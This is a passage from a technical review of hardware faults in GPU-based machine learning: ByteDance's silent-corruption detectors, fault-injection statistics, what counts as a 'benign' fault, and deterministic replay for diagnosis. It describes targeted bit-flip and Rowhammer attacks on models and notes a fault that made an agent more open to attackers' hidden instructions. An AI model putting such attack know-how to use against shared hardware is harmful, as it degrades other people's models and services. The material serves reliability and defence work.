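Tyagi and colleagues rank an 8-bit floating-point format as the most resilient, followed by bfloat16 and float16, because final perplexity varied least in that format. This ranking leaves out crashed runs, which have no final perplexity. In the smaller model, 41.9% of the 8-bit runs crashed, compared with 26.9% in bfloat16 and 16.7% in float16, so the ranking is reversed for an engineer who mainly wants training to finish. The 8-bit format still looks best if the main concern is a fault that makes the model worse without being noticed, since only 0.5% of its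 runs finished with a changed perplexity.

### Errors found in production training

Injection experiments use far higher fault rates than real training jobs have. Lei and colleagues instead searched for errors in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, using AEGIS, the detector that found the 18 incidents described earlier. AEGIS checks computations during training, whereas SDCHunter replays a job after something looks wrong.

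One method adds almost no overhead because it compares results that training already computes twice. To save memory, the software often discards activations after the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. With deterministic settings, both results should match bit for bit, so AEGIS compares a fingerprint of each. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents.

The other six came from checksums and related warnings. Ma and colleagues had tried checksums on their defective nodes without reliable results. Lei and colleagues attribute the difficulty with such checks to rounding, because summing the rounded bfloat16 outputs can produce a larger discrepancy than the fault does. AEGIS instead sums the float32 totals before the chip rounds them. In an injection test, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for checksums from bfloat16 outputs to detect them as reliably.

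For attention, AEGIS uses a property of softmax. If $P$ holds the attention weights and $dO$ is the gradient of the attention output, the gradient of the values is $dV = P^T dO$. Each token's attention weights add up to one, so

$$\mathbf{1}^T dV = (P\mathbf{1})^T dO = \mathbf{1}^T dO$$

The column sums of $dV$ and $dO$ must therefore agree, apart from rounding. An error in the attention weights usually breaks this equality too. AEGIS confirms most suspicious results by repeating the computation when the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data, which helped keep the overhead at 0.86%.

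Thirteen of the 18 incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs. The errors could be very large. On one GPU, a matrix multiplication that should have given −8.58 × 10²⁰ occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. Other checks later found one more faulty GPU, which had caused an error in a part of the model that AEGIS doesn't cover.

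The 15 incidents without a visible training failure may still have been harmful. AEGIS reports confirmed errors so that engineers can remove the GPU and resume from an earlier checkpoint. Lei and colleagues don't report what would have happened to the models if training had continued.

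## What it takes to call a fault benign

ByteDance's detector found 18 cases of data corruption during training, and 15 of them caused no visible failure. Whether those 15 faults were benign depends on what the word means. Researchers use it in at least four senses, and each implies a different test:

- Bit test: every bit of the output is the same as in the clean run.
- Decision test: the label, answer or action is the same, though the numbers behind it may differ.
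- Accuracy test: the system is right as often as before, though individual answers may differ.
- Consequence test: nothing that matters to the user or the surrounding system gets worse.

Tung and colleagues apply the bit test to the output memory of a simulated GPU, while Li and colleagues mainly apply the decision test to image classifiers.

A fault can pass the accuracy test and still fail the consequence test. When Rubey and colleagues replayed one such fault in an agent, the agent completed about as many tasks as before, but attackers' hidden instructions succeeded in 43% of cases instead of 31%.

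A fault that passes the bit test also passes the other three, as long as the comparison includes everything the computation leaves behind, such as cached values and updated weights. The consequence test can be stricter or looser than the decision test. If a fault makes a car's classifier label a van as a truck, the decision has changed, but the car probably still brakes. If a fault lowers the confidence in the right label from 82% to 62%, the decision is the same, but a car that brakes only above 70% confidence won't brake.

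### The usual argument

Few papers write the argument out in full, but a claim that a fault is benign usually rests on five premises:

1. The output was unchanged in the tests.
2. The tests represent real use.
3. The output measure captures what matters.
4. The fault struck at random.
5. The fault does not persist.

If all five are true, it is reasonable to expect the fault to do no harm in use. Any one of them can be false while the others are true.

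### Unchanged output

A short series of tests can easily miss a serious failure. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, tested OPT-125M, a small language model, with its weights stored as 8-bit integers. In each of 500 trials, they flipped each weight bit in the model's linear layers with a probability of 0.03%. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but in 26 of them (5.2%) it rose above 100, which Liu and Chen count as catastrophic. The worst trial reached 6,442. An experimenter who stopped after 20 trials would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no catastrophic failure.

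The answer to this objection is to run more trials and state what they rule out. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a fault causes no failures in $n$ random trials, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about $3/n$. Liu and Chen saw no catastrophic failures in experiments of 1,000 random trials on models protected by their defence, but the true rate for a protected model could still be as high as about 0.3% per trial.

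The bound covers only failures that the test can detect. In Liu and Chen's experiment, a model with a perplexity of 99 would count as a success, so the 0.3% bound applies only to the worst collapses. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who compile medical evidence, recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients the trial followed, and for how long.

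### Tests and real use

Many faults look benign in a test only because the test never activates them. Before simulating faults in a GPU, Tung and colleagues checked which possible fault locations each test program could reach. For one typical program, this reduced the number of locations from 6,925 to 1,507. Faults in the other 78% would have looked benign in any run of that program, but a different program might activate them.

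Tests can also miss real defects. Zheng and colleagues compared several ways of finding GPUs that ByteDance had confirmed as defective in production. Standard hardware tools found 30% of them, and a popular stress test found 20%. A method that searches for inputs likely to expose errors found 37.5%.

An engineer can test with the real workload, as ByteDance does when it replays the model and data that triggered an alarm. This supports a narrow claim, for example that a fault is benign for one model in one number format on one kind of input. If any of these changes, the claim needs new evidence. It can also need new evidence after a software update, because the same layer may then run on different circuits.

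### What the measure leaves out

An output measure can miss the harm a fault does. For the agent that became easier to manipulate, the task score didn't include security. Other scores leave out running costs, delays, or damage to stored values that only a later request will read.

One remedy is to list the possible harms before the experiment and measure each one, but nobody can prove that the list is complete. Rubey and colleagues found the security effect because their benchmark already included attacks.

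Another remedy is to use the bit test, which counts a fault as benign only if every token, tool call and stored value matches the clean run. No measure based on these can then be worse, so the experimenter doesn't need to know in advance what matters. But the test also rejects many harmless faults, and it works only if clean runs repeat exactly.

### Random and chosen faults

Hardware defects already strain the assumption that faults strike at random, since they favour certain circuits, bits and operations. Deliberate attacks break it completely.

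Let $h_i$ be the harm from flipping bit $i$ in a model with $N$ bits. An experiment with random flips estimates the average, but an attacker who can choose the bit cares about the maximum:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_{\max} = \max_i h_i$$

If a few bits out of many millions can ruin a model, the average damage from random faults can be close to zero even though the worst case is total failure. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) demonstrated this on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 93 million weight bits. Flipping 13 chosen bits reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while flipping 100 random bits reduced it by less than one percentage point. The chance that 100 random flips include even one of those 13 bits is about 1 in 70,000.

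Liu and Chen's results allow a rough estimate of how rare such bits are in a language model. The layers they tested in OPT-125M have about 680 million weight bits, and each trial flipped about 200,000 of them. In the catastrophic trials they examined closely, a single flip was enough to reproduce the collapse. If that was true of all 26 catastrophic trials, about 180 bits in the whole model could each cause a collapse alone, or about one in four million. An experiment with one random flip per run would need about 11 million runs for a 95% chance of hitting at least one of them.

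*GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first successful Rowhammer attack on the memory of Nvidia GPUs. In a Rowhammer attack, a program deliberately flips bits in memory that it has no permission to change. The flips reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. Error-correcting memory prevented that attack, but a newer one can overwhelm error correction. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity for research, warned its members about the newer attack in August 2026. It advised them to keep error correction on but not to rely on it alone.

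The best argument for assuming that faults are random is that such an attacker must be able to run programs on the same GPU. The newer attack has also caused bit flips on only four workstation GPU models so far. An operator who controls all the software on its GPUs can reasonably treat faults as accidents.

This defence fails where strangers share a GPU, and the relevant evidence there is a search for the most harmful flips. Liu and Chen ran such searches against their protected models. A search that finds nothing shows only that this method failed, and a better one might succeed. The $3/n$ bound doesn't apply, because the search doesn't sample bits at random.

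### Faults that persist

A wrong value in memory can affect thousands of later computations. Yamamoto and Matsuura found that an error in a shared cache altered responses for as long as they tracked it. Errors in queries and keys during training can have a lasting effect on the loss.

A small risk per use then adds up. If a fault spoils an answer with probability $q$, the probability of at least one spoiled answer in $k$ independent uses is

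$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.001$, a single test would almost certainly show nothing wrong. Over 10,000 requests, the same fault would spoil about ten answers, and the chance that it would spoil none is about 1 in 22,000.

A transient computation fault in a trained model often leaves no lasting errors in the computer. The GPU discards the activations when the request ends, and engineers can check the weights and any cached values by comparing their hashes with those of known good copies. The hashes don't cover effects outside the computer, such as a payment that an agent has already made. They also can't rule out a defective circuit that will produce the same error again.

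### Testing outputs or tracing errors

One way to gather evidence is to test only the final outputs. The argument for this is that errors harm people only through what the system outputs or does. An output test covers every route an error can take, including routes no analyst has thought of, and takes little more computation than an ordinary run.

Checking internal values, by contrast, produces many false alarms. Li and colleagues warn that detectors based on bit-by-bit comparison may flag many errors that the network later masks. When AlexNet ran in 32-bit floating point, only 0.38% of the faults changed the top label, so a check that flagged every fault as it happened would have raised about 260 alarms for each changed label.

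Tracing is also slow. Hashing the result of every GPU operation made training take nearly eight times as long in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Close monitoring also changed how defective GPUs behaved. Traces can be misleading too, for instance when normalisation shrinks a deviation but erases the correct values.

Tracing can show why a fault did not change a model's prediction, which an output test cannot. Suppose that two faults each leave a classifier's label unchanged in 1,000 tests. The first corrupts a value, but the correct and corrupted values are both negative in every test, so ReLU sets either one to zero. The second reduces the top label's lead in the logits by 1, but that lead is never below 3 in the tests. The output tests give both faults the same upper limit of 0.3% on how often they change the label. The traces show that the first fault could matter if an input made either value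 positive, and that the second will change the label whenever the lead would otherwise be below 1, so an engineer can look for such inputs.

In Liu and Chen's work, for example, output tests showed that about 5% of trials ended in collapse, but not what those trials had in common. In several of these trials, Liu and Chen narrowed the flipped bits down to single flips that reproduced the damage. All of these were in weights that multiply the same activation channel. Its values reached about 6, while those of neighbouring channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. An error of $\Delta W$ in a weight changes the output by $x\,\Delta W$, where $x$ is the activation, so the same flip did about 30 times as much damage there.

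This explanation led to the defence. Liu and Chen multiply the activations $X$ by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ (one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length) and the weights $W$ by its transpose:

$$Y = XW = (XQ)(Q^T W)$$

Apart from rounding, the result is the same, but $Q$ spreads the large channel over many others. In the simplest case, it turns the pair (6, 0) into (4.2, 4.2). The output tests alone wouldn't have suggested this remedy. Processing the prompt took 5.2–14.1% longer with it on the four models for which Liu and Chen measured the slowdown.

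Knowing the mechanism can also justify a stronger claim than the number of trials does. In the shared-cache study, 120 trials showed no effect on users with a different prefix, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate of 2.5%. Those users' computations never read the damaged number, which is a stronger reason to expect no effect.

The choice between the two approaches depends mainly on how far the claim goes beyond the tests. If a failure rate of one in a thousand is acceptable and the workload is stable, 3,000 output tests are enough and nobody needs to explain the masking. A limit of one in a billion would take three billion tests, so in practice it also requires an explanation. That explanation needs testing too, for instance by choosing inputs for which the trace predicts a wrong answer and checking whether the model gives one.

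The overhead of tracing is a good reason not to monitor every operation in production, but a much weaker reason not to trace a few hundred injected faults offline. Researchers should use output tests to judge whether a fault did harm under the tested conditions. Traces are most useful for predicting its effects under other conditions.

### Ten runs from one checkpoint

All of this assumes the engineer knows there was a fault. In practice, a loss spike or an odd answer may come from hardware, software, or what the model has learned.

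Zheng and colleagues describe a training job at ByteDance whose loss suddenly spiked. There were ten runs on the same cluster from the same checkpoint, and the paper describes the results of eight:

| Run | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Similar large spikes |
| 3 and 4 | No spike |
| 5, 6, 8 and 9 | Spikes at completely different steps |

The first two runs were consistent with a software bug or a bad batch of data. The two clean runs made engineers suspect the hardware, and the later spikes strengthened that suspicion, because an ordinary bug tends to cause a failure at the same point each time. The engineers stopped training, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

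The offline confirmation is stronger evidence than the pattern of spikes, which was not proof on its own. Software whose result depends on timing can also fail at different steps, and so can a model close to instability, since small rounding differences may decide whether its loss jumps.

The two clean runs could also easily have led engineers to blame the wrong cause. Six of the eight runs spiked. If every run had a 75% chance of spiking, two runs in a row would be clean by luck one time in 16. If someone had changed a line of code just before run 3, the change would have looked like a fix.

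A hardware error can look even more like a bug when it crashes the program. In another ByteDance case, a defective GPU corrupted the token counts for each expert in a mixture-of-experts model. The program stopped a few lines later because two tensors had incompatible sizes, although the code at that line was correct.

A normal loss curve does not show that the hardware is sound. Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of tensor values by 1% or 10% during training. At first the loss differed from the clean run's by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

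### What a deterministic replay can settle

A deterministic replay removes much of this ambiguity. With the same checkpoint, data, software and order of operations, two healthy groups of machines should produce identical bits. ByteDance found that deterministic training reduced debugging time by 70%. The replay has three main outcomes:

| Result of the replay | Likely source | What else could explain it |
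|---|---|---|
| The groups disagree | A hardware error in one group | Software that is not fully deterministic |
| The groups agree and the spike returns | Software, data or the model itself | A checkpoint that was already corrupt, or the same flaw in every chip |
| The groups agree and the spike does not return | A transient or rare fault in the original run | Software that was not deterministic in the original run |

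The method used at ByteDance assumes that at least one group is healthy. If every group makes the same error, comparing them won't reveal it, and engineers have to use machines they already know are good.

A corrupt checkpoint is harder to notice. If a fault damaged the weights before the software saved them, both groups start from the same wrong numbers. They agree at every step and may reproduce the spike exactly, so a hardware problem looks like a software problem. Replaying from an earlier checkpoint can expose the corruption.

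A clean replay is weak evidence when a defect rarely causes errors. Some of ByteDance's defective GPUs produced a wrong tensor in only one replay out of 100 million. By the $3/n$ rule, ruling out a higher rate would take 300 million clean replays. If a defect visibly affects the loss at a rate of 0.01%, Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding it through ordinary reruns that check only the loss takes about 2.9 times as much computing as the full training run.

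A replay also can't distinguish a deterministic bug from a weakness in what the model has learned, because both repeat exactly. One way to tell them apart is to replace the suspect operation with an independent implementation while keeping the weights and data the same. If the spike disappears, the original software is the most likely cause. But the new version may round differently, which alone can move a spike in an unstable model. Comparing the operation's outputs with a high-precision calculation is a more direct test.

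Similar reasoning applies to an odd answer from a deployed model. Engineers can repeat the request on another machine, with a verified copy of the weights and the same software and random seed. If the odd answer recurs, a defect in the first machine is unlikely to be the cause. If it doesn't, the cause may be hardware or a difference in rounding, which can arise if the model processed the original request together with other users' requests. The test is possible only if the service recorded the full input and the seed.

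### Evidence for each claim

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Every bit is unchanged | Clean runs that match exactly; a bit-for-bit match of the output and of any stored values; confirmation that the fault was active during the tests |
| The decision is unchanged | A definition of "same decision", fixed in advance; a comparison with the clean run for every input; enough inputs on which the top two options are close |
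| Average accuracy is unchanged | The largest acceptable drop, fixed in advance; a margin of error smaller than that drop; separate counts of the answers that the fault spoiled and corrected |
| No consequence that matters follows | A list of possible harms with a measure for each; tests of the whole system, including later use of stored values; the rate and duration of the faults; a search for the worst case if an attacker could choose the fault |

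For the bit and decision tests, the number of trials without a single failure determines how strong a claim the evidence supports:

| Claimed upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|
| 5% | 60 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

The trials have to be independent and match the claim. A claim about one particular fault needs many different inputs, while a claim about faults in general also needs many different faults. If one trial fails, the limit rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

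The accuracy test needs a different calculation because it measures a net change. If a fault changes 5% of a model's answers, half for the better and half for the worse, measuring the net change to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 1,900 questions.

For the consequence test, the engineer also has to multiply the share of faults that cause a failure by how often faults occur. Li and colleagues estimate about 20 bit errors per billion hours for each megabit of on-chip memory. The largest buffer in their version of the Eyeriss accelerator holds about 6.3 megabits, so it would have about 128 errors per billion hours. To keep this buffer's failures below one per billion hours, at most 0.8% of those errors can cause a failure. Supporting that limit would take about 385 injections with no failures. This calculation applies only to random transient faults. The failure rate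 of a defective chip depends on how often its workload triggers the defect.
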